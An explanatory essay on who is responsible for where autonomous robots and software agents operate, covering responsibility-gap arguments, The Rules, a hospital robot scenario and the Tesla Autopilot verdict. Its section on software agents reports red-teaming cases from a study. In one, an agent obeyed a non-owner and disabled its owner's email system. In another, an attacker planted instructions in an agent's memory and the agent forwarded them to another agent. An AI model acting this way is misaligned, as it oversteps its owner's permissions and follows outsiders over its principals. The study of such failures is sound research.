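# Human responsibility for where autonomous robots operate, and when to stop relying on them

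## Why responsibility for a robot includes responsibility for its setting

An autonomous robot is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the physical world for some period without a person directing each one. Driverless taxis, warehouse carriers, delivery robots and some military aircraft fit this definition to different degrees. People decide where even a highly independent robot works, who will be near it, what protects them and how long the arrangement lasts. A good part of the danger comes from where people put the robot, but much of the long debate among philosophers, engineers and lawyers over who is responsible when a robot does harm has focused on the machine itself.

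A welding arm on a car assembly line swings a heavy steel limb along the same path all day, and many such arms cannot detect a person in the way. This hardly matters behind a locked fence, but if the arm runs the same program in an open workshop where people walk past, it will sooner or later hit someone. The arm behaves the same way in both places, and the difference in risk comes from somebody's decision about the fence.

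Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* opens with a dilemma that moral philosophers have studied at length, in which a signalman can let a runaway train kill five workers or divert it towards one. The philosopher Peter Danielson, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a passenger lift is in effect a robot train, but no lift faces this dilemma because an enclosed vertical track keeps people out of its path. Because the builders walled in the shaft, nobody had to work out how a lift should choose between five people and one.

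### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A machine is more autonomous the longer it can work without people and the more varied the conditions it can cope with. They often distinguish this from automation, in which a machine repeats a task that someone specified in advance. An autonomous machine can manage, up to a point, in situations nobody specified. By that standard the welding arm is automated, while a hospital carrier that finds another route when a bed blocks the corridor has some autonomy, though not much. The carrier also works without a fence, which is why deciding where a robot should operate gets harder as robots become more capable.

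Moral philosophers mean something much stronger by autonomy. An autonomous person governs her own conduct by reasons that she can examine and reject, which is a large part of why others may hold her accountable. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, describes colleagues who consider a moral machine a kind of joke, on the grounds that people can be moral only because they are free to choose their own paths, while machines follow instructions. In a reply to Allen's essay, the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy says he wants machines that act independently, "which is not the same as autonomously".

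Problems arise when people read the philosophical meaning into the engineering word. "The robot decided to turn left" is a harmless way of saying that its software selected one of several options. After an accident, the same sentence can suggest that the decision belonged only to the robot. But although the hospital carrier picked its own route, people decided whether it should share a corridor with patients.

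Danielson also objects that the word "autonomy" biases the choice of remedy. If autonomy is what makes a robot interesting, an autonomous solution will seem natural, and people may forget to ask whether the job needs autonomy at all. The alternatives he lists are keeping the robot away from most people, as factories and mines do, and keeping a person in control of it. Surgical robots work under a surgeon's close, real-time control, and he thinks this control is why they are allowed in a field as ethically constrained as medicine.

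### The robot, its surroundings and the people responsible

A robot in service is one component of a sociotechnical system that also includes the people, rules, habits and infrastructure it needs to work. Its context of use is the physical, social and institutional setting in which it operates, which may differ from the one its makers had in mind. Danielson mentions the robotic arms that Los Angeles introduced for collecting rubbish. The arm gave the driver a powerful extension on the side of a large truck, but its introduction also removed the second crew member, who might have watched the arm. A safety assessment of the arm alone would miss the loss of that crew member.

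People have three main roles in relation to such a system. The developer builds it, the deployer puts it to work in a given place, and the supervisor watches it and can intervene. One company may do all three, as some driverless taxi operators do. Or a manufacturer may sell a carrier robot to a hospital, which then asks a porter to supervise it. Each of them then controls part of the setting but knows only some of it. The manufacturer knows what the sensors miss, the hospital knows what the corridor is like at visiting time, and the porter can see that the floor is wet today.

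*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes rules on "moral responsibility for computer artifacts" from a collective effort led by the computer ethicist Keith Miller. Under those rules, the people who design, develop and deploy a computational artefact share responsibility for it, and they can do their work responsibly only if they take account of the sociotechnical systems around it. A developer therefore cannot fulfil that responsibility just by delivering a machine that meets its specification and leaving the rest to the buyer.

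Responsibility for a robot's setting covers more than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility that people ascribe after an event from responsibility they ascribe beforehand. For example, someone who sees a person drowning ought to attempt a rescue, even before anyone has grounds to praise or blame her. Most decisions about a robot's setting involve this forward-looking responsibility. The hospital has a duty to its patients to think about the corridor whether or not anyone gets hurt. A harm may still leave a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame but no person meets the usual conditions for it. Even then, particular people had duties beforehand, which they either met or did not.

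### Murphy and Woods against Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots leave out all these people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws of conduct, which have since shaped what much of the public expects of real robots. In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a human factors specialist at Ohio State University, argued in their essay *Beyond Asimov* that the laws were the wrong framework and offered three other laws.

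| Matter | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A robot may not injure a person, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. | People may not deploy a robot unless it and those who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| Dealing with people | A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the safety law. | "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." |
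| Self-protection | A robot must protect itself unless that conflicts with safety or obedience. | A robot needs enough autonomy for its situation to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to others and that the other two laws hold. |

To avoid injuring people, a robot has to recognise them reliably, judge what they intend and interpret the scene they are in. As part of their case against Asimov, Murphy and Woods argued that no robot could do this infallibly. Many of the machines said to recognise humans in 2009 in fact responded to heat and motion, cues that work only in constrained surroundings. Whether such a robot could obey Asimov's safety law therefore depended on where somebody had put it.

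They connected this with a warning about literal-minded machines from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. A robot acts on a model of the world and has no way to check whether that model matches its actual surroundings. Suppose the welding arm's program assumes an empty cell. If a cleaner has climbed in, the arm still follows the same path, and by every standard it has, it is working correctly. The check has to come from outside the model, whether from a lock on the gate, a sensor that someone thought to add, or a person with a stop button.

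Machines can now hold open-ended conversations, which Murphy and Woods thought was beyond them, and machine vision has improved enormously. Better perception makes mismatches between a machine's model and the world rarer, but it does not obviously eliminate them, since a system that detects unfamiliar conditions still relies on somebody's assumptions about what those conditions look like. How far the warning still applies is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by machine and place.

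Murphy and Woods's main objection to Asimov's safety law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety in everything that happens between robots and people. This objection does not depend on the state of the technology. In law, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. Accordingly, after an accident people look for whoever set the device up wrongly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods describe accountability as a two-way practice in which people expect that others may ask them to explain their decisions, prepare for that, and face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. A robot that could not take part in this practice would not be a moral agent, however good its sensors. They also note that organisations commonly abuse the practice by blaming "human error" for an accident that happened while the system was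 operating autonomously.

Their own safety law therefore governs the human act of deploying a robot. They had reason to think roboticists needed such a law. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a car driving autonomously, without having obtained all the permissions, and got as far as Kansas before this caused trouble. The essay criticizes some research groups for coming to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission. It also rejects unpredictability as an excuse. A designer may be unable to foresee a particular disturbance, but disturbances of some kind are almost certain, so she has to design for them. In 2009, for instance, robots commonly lost radio contact, yet returning home when the signal dropped was not a standard feature.

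A buyer who deploys a robot is as responsible as its developer for misjudging the context of use. Since the 1960s engineers had known how to build machines that a person drives but whose software blocks dangerous moves, such as driving into an obstacle, unless the person explicitly orders them. The extra sensors cost money, and Murphy and Woods thought customers were "wildly overconfident" that trouble outside the expected conditions would seldom arise.

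The law about roles concerns the robot's social setting. Asimov assumed that humans give orders and robots obey, but a robot in a public place meets people with very different relationships to it. It might properly ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. In a hospital hall, avoiding collisions with people may not be enough, and perhaps the robot should acknowledge them too. The self-protection law also requires control to pass smoothly between machine and person when conditions change, because clumsy transfers are a known cause of failure.

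Murphy and Woods distinguished functional from operational morality to describe the difference between the two sets of laws. Functional morality, which Asimov's laws presuppose, is a machine's capacity to make moral decisions itself. Operational morality links what a robot does, or fails to do, with the decisions, assumptions, analyses and investments of the people who make, commission, deploy and handle it. Those decisions include where to send the robot, which a person would still choose even if the robot had excellent judgement. Murphy and Woods held that these links would remain important however far autonomy advanced.

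### Wallach and Allen's position

The idea of functional morality came from *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. They take the idea more seriously than Murphy and Woods do. Danielson summarises the book as arguing that artificial moral agents are possible and desirable, and that a machine counts as one if it monitors and adjusts its behaviour in view of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, even if it isn't conscious.

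According to the reasoning explained in Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, designers can settle the moral questions in advance as long as they can foresee what a machine will meet. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, the machine has to weigh moral considerations in choosing what to do. Philosophy Now's review of *Moral Machines* reports the practical conclusion that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more it needs ethical subroutines that evaluate its possible actions before it carries them out.

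Wallach and Allen's example is the American power blackout of 2003, in which software at power plants began shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. Danielson finds it a poor guide to robots in general. A continental power grid is very different from a service robot, and a firm that sends software to collect personal data from the web cannot claim that it had no time for human oversight. A more general problem with the argument is that a machine's predictability depends partly on its surroundings, which the deployer chooses. If a robot meets situations that its designers did not foresee, one alternative to giving it moral judgement is to restrict it to a smaller area.

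The judgement itself would have to be sensitive to context, and nobody knows how to write that down as rules. In his interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen says he began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. By the end of *Moral Machines*, he and Wallach had concluded that this was unworkable for decisions in real time. Dancy goes further, saying that what is appropriate in one situation may be wrong in another that differs only slightly. He says there are no general criteria even for negligence, though competent people recognise it case by case. Allen largely agrees, and treats moral principles as rules of thumb. If Dancy and Allen are right, a robot's good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence that it will behave well in the next.

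In the title of their chapter in *Robot ethics*, edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012), the two men asked whether moral machines are a contradiction in terms or an abdication of human responsibility. Allen's colleagues saw a contradiction. Abdication is the more troubling charge for anyone who deploys robots, because people who expect a machine to behave well may take less care over where they send it.

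Allen told Dancy that even if full moral agency is out of reach, he would want a much more detailed case about the risks before giving up on more limited moral machines. Wallach (2013) sounds more cautious. In slides for a talk, he invoked the legal category of *mala in se*, things wrong in themselves, because robots are unpredictable, cannot be fully controlled and make responsibility difficult or impossible to attribute, and expressly not because they are machines. He wanted a discussion of when robots really are an extension of human will and when their actions pass beyond direct human control, and he ended by calling for limits. The two positions are compatible, since Allen's concerns building limited moral machines and Wallach's concerns where to let machines act, but they favor different choices when someone has to decide about a particular robot.

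A later case shows how easily people skip that decision. The Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a conversation with both men, discusses a website that let the public consult an experimental moral adviser. Opening this research experiment to everyone changed its context of use, but its makers added disclaimers only after visitors found that quite simple keywords could trigger its mistakes. The disclaimers, which came with three boxes to tick, explained that the makers had never intended the adviser for serious use.

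Visitors to a website can usually ignore a bad answer. People near a robot may be unable to ignore what it does, and some will come to rely on it, so they are harmed or stranded if it fails or someone switches it off. This raises the questions of who is responsible for the decision to put it among them, what must be in place before anyone makes that decision, and when the people in charge should stop relying on the robot.

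## Moral responsibility when a robot causes harm

When a robot hurts someone, its makers and users may truthfully say that they could not have predicted what it did. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame in such cases, and that these cases will become more common as machines learn more of their behaviour after leaving the factory. Others think this overlooks the people who decided to deploy a machine whose behaviour they could not predict.

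### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The operator is responsible for the results while the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias considers this fair because responsibility follows control, and an operator who knows from the manual what the machine will do can decide how to use it. Even a candle has a kind of unwritten manual, so a man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

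A learning machine changes its own rules of action during use, so no manual can describe all of its behaviour in advance. In one example, Matthias imagines a more advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began distributing in 1999. The robot experiments with its gait and finds that galloping makes its battery last longer. It gallops round the flat, collides with a small child and injures him. The parents only switched the toy on, and nobody at the manufacturer programmed it to gallop.

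The argument has four steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. The maker and the user of a learning machine have too little control over the particular act, and could not have predicted it.
3. The machine itself is not a proper object of blame.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and living with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

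Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons and reached a more restrictive conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn and finds that none of them can satisfactorily be held responsible. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held to account for the deaths in it, both because we owe even an enemy that much respect and because war crimes could not otherwise be prosecuted. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He accepts that war sometimes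 produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, but objects to a weapon that would typically produce deaths of this kind.

### Blaming the machine

Most philosophers agree with Sparrow that it makes no sense to blame today's machines. A common reason is that a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Sparrow, among others, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

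The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed, as a compromise, that artificial agents are accountable without being responsible. They compare these agents to dogs, which people correct for bad behaviour without considering them morally responsible. People can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. This may well prevent the next injury, but it gives the injured person no explanation. The ethicist Deborah Johnson also objects that treating machines as moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them.

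*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that arises from crediting machines with partial agency they don't have. It argues that because a machine can't bear responsibility, all of it stays with people: designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking its output. This allocation is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the machine's incapacity alone. An avalanche can't bear responsibility either, and sometimes nobody is to blame for one. Closing the gap requires showing what people did that makes them responsible for the harm.

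The public is less sure than philosophers that machines are blameless. *Who is responsible?*, a review by Stedtler and Leventi (2025), describes an experiment in which participants blamed a robot almost as much as its human counterpart when the experimenters portrayed the robot as autonomous, and about as much as environmental factors when they portrayed it as non-autonomous. Another study in the review found that people attributed more responsibility to partners with less apparent agency. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it suggests that how a company describes its robot could affect whom people blame after an accident.

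### What makers and users control

The case for a gap therefore depends on whether makers and users lack control and foresight. Part of Sparrow's argument relies on autonomy in the philosophers' sense. He says that if an agent acts from ends it has in some way chosen, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A hospital carrier has not chosen its ends, so this argument does not apply to it. Sparrow takes no position on whether weapons could ever have this kind of autonomy, and adds that unpredictability alone raises hard questions.

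How unpredictable an act is depends on how one describes it. Nobody at Sony could have foreseen that a particular robot dog would gallop into a particular child. But it is not hard to foresee that a robot free to change its gait may start moving faster, or that some buyers have small children, and a speed limit would have addressed both risks. Matthias explains that a system using reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, has to make errors in the place where it works. If errors are certain, the people who let a machine learn among the public can at least ask how bad those errors could be. Another of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The learning system can cause delays like this without having any influence over the brakes.

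Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. It is the main point for Johnson and her colleague Merel Noorman in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*. They argue that any responsibility gap would result from human decisions to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave. In their view, engineers will understand in general how a learning system works even if they cannot predict each act. Somebody will have decided to trust the system despite that unpredictability, and to do without social practices that make people answer for the decision.

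Their overarching principle is that responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents, whether robots or software, lies with human beings. They add four recommendations:

- People should understand an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, so that those who buy, test, monitor and maintain it stay visible.
- Developers should deal with responsibility early. Google's self-driving cars were already on the streets before much debate about liability began, by which time engineers had made many of the decisions about how the cars should behave. A recorder that helps investigators reconstruct an accident has to be part of the design.
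- Anyone who calls a system autonomous should specify in what respect. A drone that takes off and lands by itself in normal conditions may still need an operator who understands its state when conditions are irregular.
- People should think in terms of responsibility practices, meaning the established ways in which a community decides who owes what and what follows from failure. Training manuals and military codes are examples, and so is an informal reprimand from a colleague.

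According to this reply, the relevant control is over the earlier decision to deploy the robot, not over the robot's act. Ordinary morality already allows this. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he chose to drink. He knew what drinking does, though, while a deployer who has tested a robot carefully may have had no comparable warning. No one ever knows completely how a machine or a new employee will behave, so Johnson and Noorman need some standard for knowing enough.

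That standard rises with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm (a program that copies itself) and lost control of it because it spread much faster than he expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, since few people then knew how worms behaved, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

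Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses the hardest cases for assigning moral responsibility. In one example, a well-run care home introduces robots that help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull far too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. We will assume that nobody was negligent.

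Porter accepts that in cases like this people may lack the control and knowledge that blame normally requires, but she denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because people delegated the task to the robot. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she separates whether harm is attributable to someone, meaning that others may morally appraise that person for it, from whether that person is blameworthy. She attributes the harm to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, including the manager on the spot and the people who designed, constrained and approved the robot for that purpose. In her view, they are blameworthy if they were negligent, if their purpose did not justify exposing people to the risk, or if they calculated the severity and likelihood of harm without bringing moral values into the assessment.

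On this account, the care home and the developers must answer to Tom. But if sparing residents and staff much painful effort justified the remaining risk, and everyone took proper care, none of them deserves blame. Johnson and Noorman's reply can therefore be extended to who must answer for unforeseeable harms, but it doesn't always identify someone who deserves blame.

A sceptic will say that this concedes Matthias's point, since Tom is in severe pain and nobody is to blame. But the absence of blame depends on a justification for using the robot, which somebody has to be able to give. The opposite objection is that attributing a harm to people who could neither foresee nor prevent it may seem like legal liability presented as moral responsibility. The best answer is probably that Tom is entitled to ask why a machine was lifting him at all, and only the people who delegated the lifting can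 tell him.

### Whether the gap is new, or a problem

People suffered harm that was nobody's fault long before robots existed. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap can't be resolved, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty.

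Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a special responsibility gap, and emphasises a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. In a 2022 article, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why anyone should worry about them. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create such gaps, and that any they do create are not necessarily a problem.

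The deflationists are right that a rare blameless accident is tolerable. Their case is weaker if such accidents become routine, or if one group gets the benefits of a machine while another suffers the injuries. Sparrow's distinction between an occasional accident and a typical result also matters outside war. A hospital whose robots injure someone every month cannot keep calling each injury bad luck when it has a record of regular injuries.

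The disagreement also persists because "responsibility" covers several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others what they did with the machine and why. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations to prevent harm. Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. A hospital where obvious negligence caused an accident would have no culpability gap, but it could have had a serious active responsibility gap for years beforehand.

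For most purposes it is enough to distinguish between duties of prevention, answerability and blame. People have duties of prevention before anything happens. A person is answerable when others may demand an explanation from her and expect her to help put things right, even if she did nothing wrong. She is to blame only if she failed in a duty and has no good excuse. Much of the literature on responsibility gaps is about blame, which a robot's unpredictability threatens most.

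### Many hands and "The Rules"

It can be hard to say who is responsible for a harm, even when every mistake that contributed to it was avoidable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the case, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might not have killed anyone without the others.

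The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing: the problem of many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for it. Her remedy depends on separating accountability, which she applies to everyone involved, from liability. A search for someone liable can stop once it has found a person to pay, and everyone else then avoids responsibility.

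Groups can lose track of who is responsible even when people make every decision. Suppose three hospital managers will approve a robot only if it is safe in the corridors and the staff can supervise it. The first manager believes both conditions hold, the second believes only that the robot is safe, and the third believes only that the staff can supervise it. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the robot goes into service, although two of the three managers think it should not. Each can defend every vote she cast. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. In settings like this, a procedure can avoid both a responsibility gap and what they call fragmented responsibility only if it leaves the decision to a single person. Few hospitals would want to be run that way, so they need a way to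 manage shared responsibility.

"The Rules", the collective effort led by Keith Miller, address this directly. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, give the text of version 27, which over 50 people from nine countries had signed. In paraphrase, the five rules are:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, together with others who do the same or who knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system.
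2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. One person's responsibility does not shrink because more people become involved, and each is answerable for the artefact's behaviour and effects as far as she could reasonably foresee them.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artefact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems around it.
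5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or those surrounding systems.

The second rule is the most important one when many people contribute to a harm. Five people who owe compensation can pay a fifth each. But if two engineers each have a duty to check a robot's brakes, each has the full duty, and the other's presence is no excuse for failing to do it. This does not make everyone equally to blame, because what a person could foresee depends on her position.

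The fourth rule limits how far she can rely on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. He solved the problem he was given without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realising that a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient to death. The programmer would have foreseen this danger if he had thought about the room.

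The Rules cover only foreseeable effects, so they don't settle Tom's case, which needs Porter's idea of delegation. They are also a pledge, and people who all accept full responsibility can still each assume that somebody else has done the checking. An organisation therefore has to give particular tasks to particular people, which is why Johnson and Noorman's responsibility practices matter. Matthias has also come to stress power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

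### A hospital robot knocks down a patient

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that learns quicker routes from experience. During visiting hours, it enters a corridor and knocks down a patient using a walking frame, breaking her hip. An investigation finds that the robot's sensor detects thin metal tubes poorly, which the developer knew from its tests. The purchaser never asked about walking frames. The ward manager had let the robot run during visiting hours because deliveries were late, and the maintainer had postponed cleaning the sensor. A visitor had propped open a door that normally kept the robot out of the corridor.

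| Person | What they owed beforehand | What they answer for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the robot around frail people, limit what route-learning can change, and tell buyers what the sensor misses. | Selling a robot with a known weakness, and what it told the hospital about it. |
| Purchaser | Check the robot against the hospital's patients and procedures, and pay for training. | Choosing it for a place where many people use frames. |
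| Ward manager | Set its hours and routes, make sure staff can stop it, and act on near misses. | Letting it run when the corridor was full. |
| Maintainer | Keep the sensor in the condition in which the developer tested it, or take the robot out of service. | The postponed cleaning, and whether she reported it. |
| Bystander | Take ordinary care, avoid tampering, and help someone who is hurt. | The open door, if he could have known what it was for. |

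The developer is just as answerable for the walking frames even though the sensor was dirty. If the developer had warned the hospital clearly, the purchaser would have more to explain, but the developer would still have to explain why the robot moved fast enough to break a hip. The maintainer's responsibility depends on facts that the investigation should look for. If she asked for time to clean the sensor and the hospital refused, much of the blame moves to whoever refused. Investigations often stop too early, at the nearest worker, and people who supervise machines are most at risk of this.

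The bystander had the least responsibility. Unless a sign explained the door, he had no reason to think a robot was relying on it. Stedtler and Leventi cite research showing that service workers and passers-by do a lot of spontaneous "accommodation work" for delivery robots in public spaces. A hospital may come to depend on visitors stepping aside without ever asking them to, and it cannot then blame a visitor who doesn't.

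If everyone had instead met their obligations, and the accident had happened because a visitor's foil balloon reflected the sensor's beam in a way no test had revealed, perhaps nobody would be to blame. The hospital would still have to explain to the patient what happened and why it used the robot, look after her, and arrange with the developer to prevent a repetition. Balloons would then be a known hazard, so the hospital and developer would not have the same excuse if a similar accident happened again. Nor would other hospitals using the same robot, provided that somebody had told them about the hazard.

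It would be easy to misjudge which of these two cases had occurred. Stedtler and Leventi note that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so after the accident the balloon may look like an obvious risk. A record of what the developer and the hospital considered before deployment, and why they accepted the remaining risks, would protect careful people from unfair blame and make it harder for careless people to claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

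### Responsibility for software agents

Software agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, raise the same questions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with several such agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the systems. In one case, a person who was not the agent's owner got it to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the secret had gone. In the paper's discussion, Shapira and colleagues describe this as deleting the owner's mail server, and ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the computer's command line, or the company that trained the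 model.

Shapira and colleagues leave open the question of who is responsible. Under The Rules, looking for only one responsible party is a mistake. The person who made the request knowingly used the agent, and the owner and the developers each had some control over what it could reach. Setting permissions for a software agent is much like deciding which corridors a robot may enter. Shapira and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so their study shows that failures can happen but provides little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

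Other recent papers also differ on how readily a person can be held responsible for what an agent does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that break into computer systems to test them, uses the law of principals and agents to argue that whoever delegates to the agent stays responsible for its foreseeable actions, and cannot pass that responsibility entirely to the model provider or the toolmaker. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) emphasises instead that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control. An agent may act on a system prompt, a user's request, the output of its tools and messages from other agents at once, which makes it hard to blame one individual. But complete control is too high a standard, since drivers lack it over their cars and we still hold them responsible for a good deal.

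The more serious worry is that partial control will be spread among so many people that none of them feels answerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. In a small example from the study by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than an agent's owner planted an editable document of instructions in its memory, and the agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. In such a case, the second agent's owner might never have heard of the attacker and could hardly be expected to foresee that message. But before connecting her agent to others, she could have asked how it would handle their instructions.

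## How the law divides responsibility

When a patient breaks a hip, somebody must bear the costs, even if philosophers cannot agree on who is to blame. Courts and legislators decide whether the patient bears them or can pass them on to someone else. They can also make people pay without blaming them, so a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if its engineers took all reasonable care. Legal responsibility for a robot therefore overlaps only partly with moral responsibility.

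### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose the patient whom the delivery robot knocked down sues the hospital for negligence. She has to prove that the hospital owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable hospital would have, and that this caused her injury. The duty is easy to prove, but the other two are harder if the robot had learned its own route. The hospital will reply that it could not have known the robot would come that way, so she has to show that a reasonable hospital would have kept it out of busy corridors whatever routes it might learn. Remote updates make her case harder still, because by the time her expert examines the robot it may be running different software, and the developer may have the only record of what changed.

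She could also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Under strict liability, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A defect in learned behaviour may be harder to prove than a crack in a welding arm, because there may be no broken part or obviously wrong line of code to find. The defect may also have appeared after the sale, so the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

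Legislators sometimes impose duties directly on deployers, such as training staff, keeping records or staying within a licensed area. Proving a breach can be simpler, because it only requires showing that the duty applied and the deployer did not meet it. But if the machine's software changes, even this may depend on which version was running at the time. A regulator usually enforces these duties, and a breach does not always entitle the injured person to damages.

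### The United States: Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, negligence and product liability law varies by state, and juries often decide how to apply it. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

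In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the punitive damages as $200 million. These add up to the $243 million verdict against Tesla, so the compensatory figures must be Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so the victims do not receive the other two-thirds if a driver like McGee cannot pay it.

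In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reports that the family and Angulo argue the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety. Their lawyer also said after the trial that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. A system that needs constant supervision is more dangerous where there are junctions and people standing by the road, and Tesla could have restricted where drivers used it.

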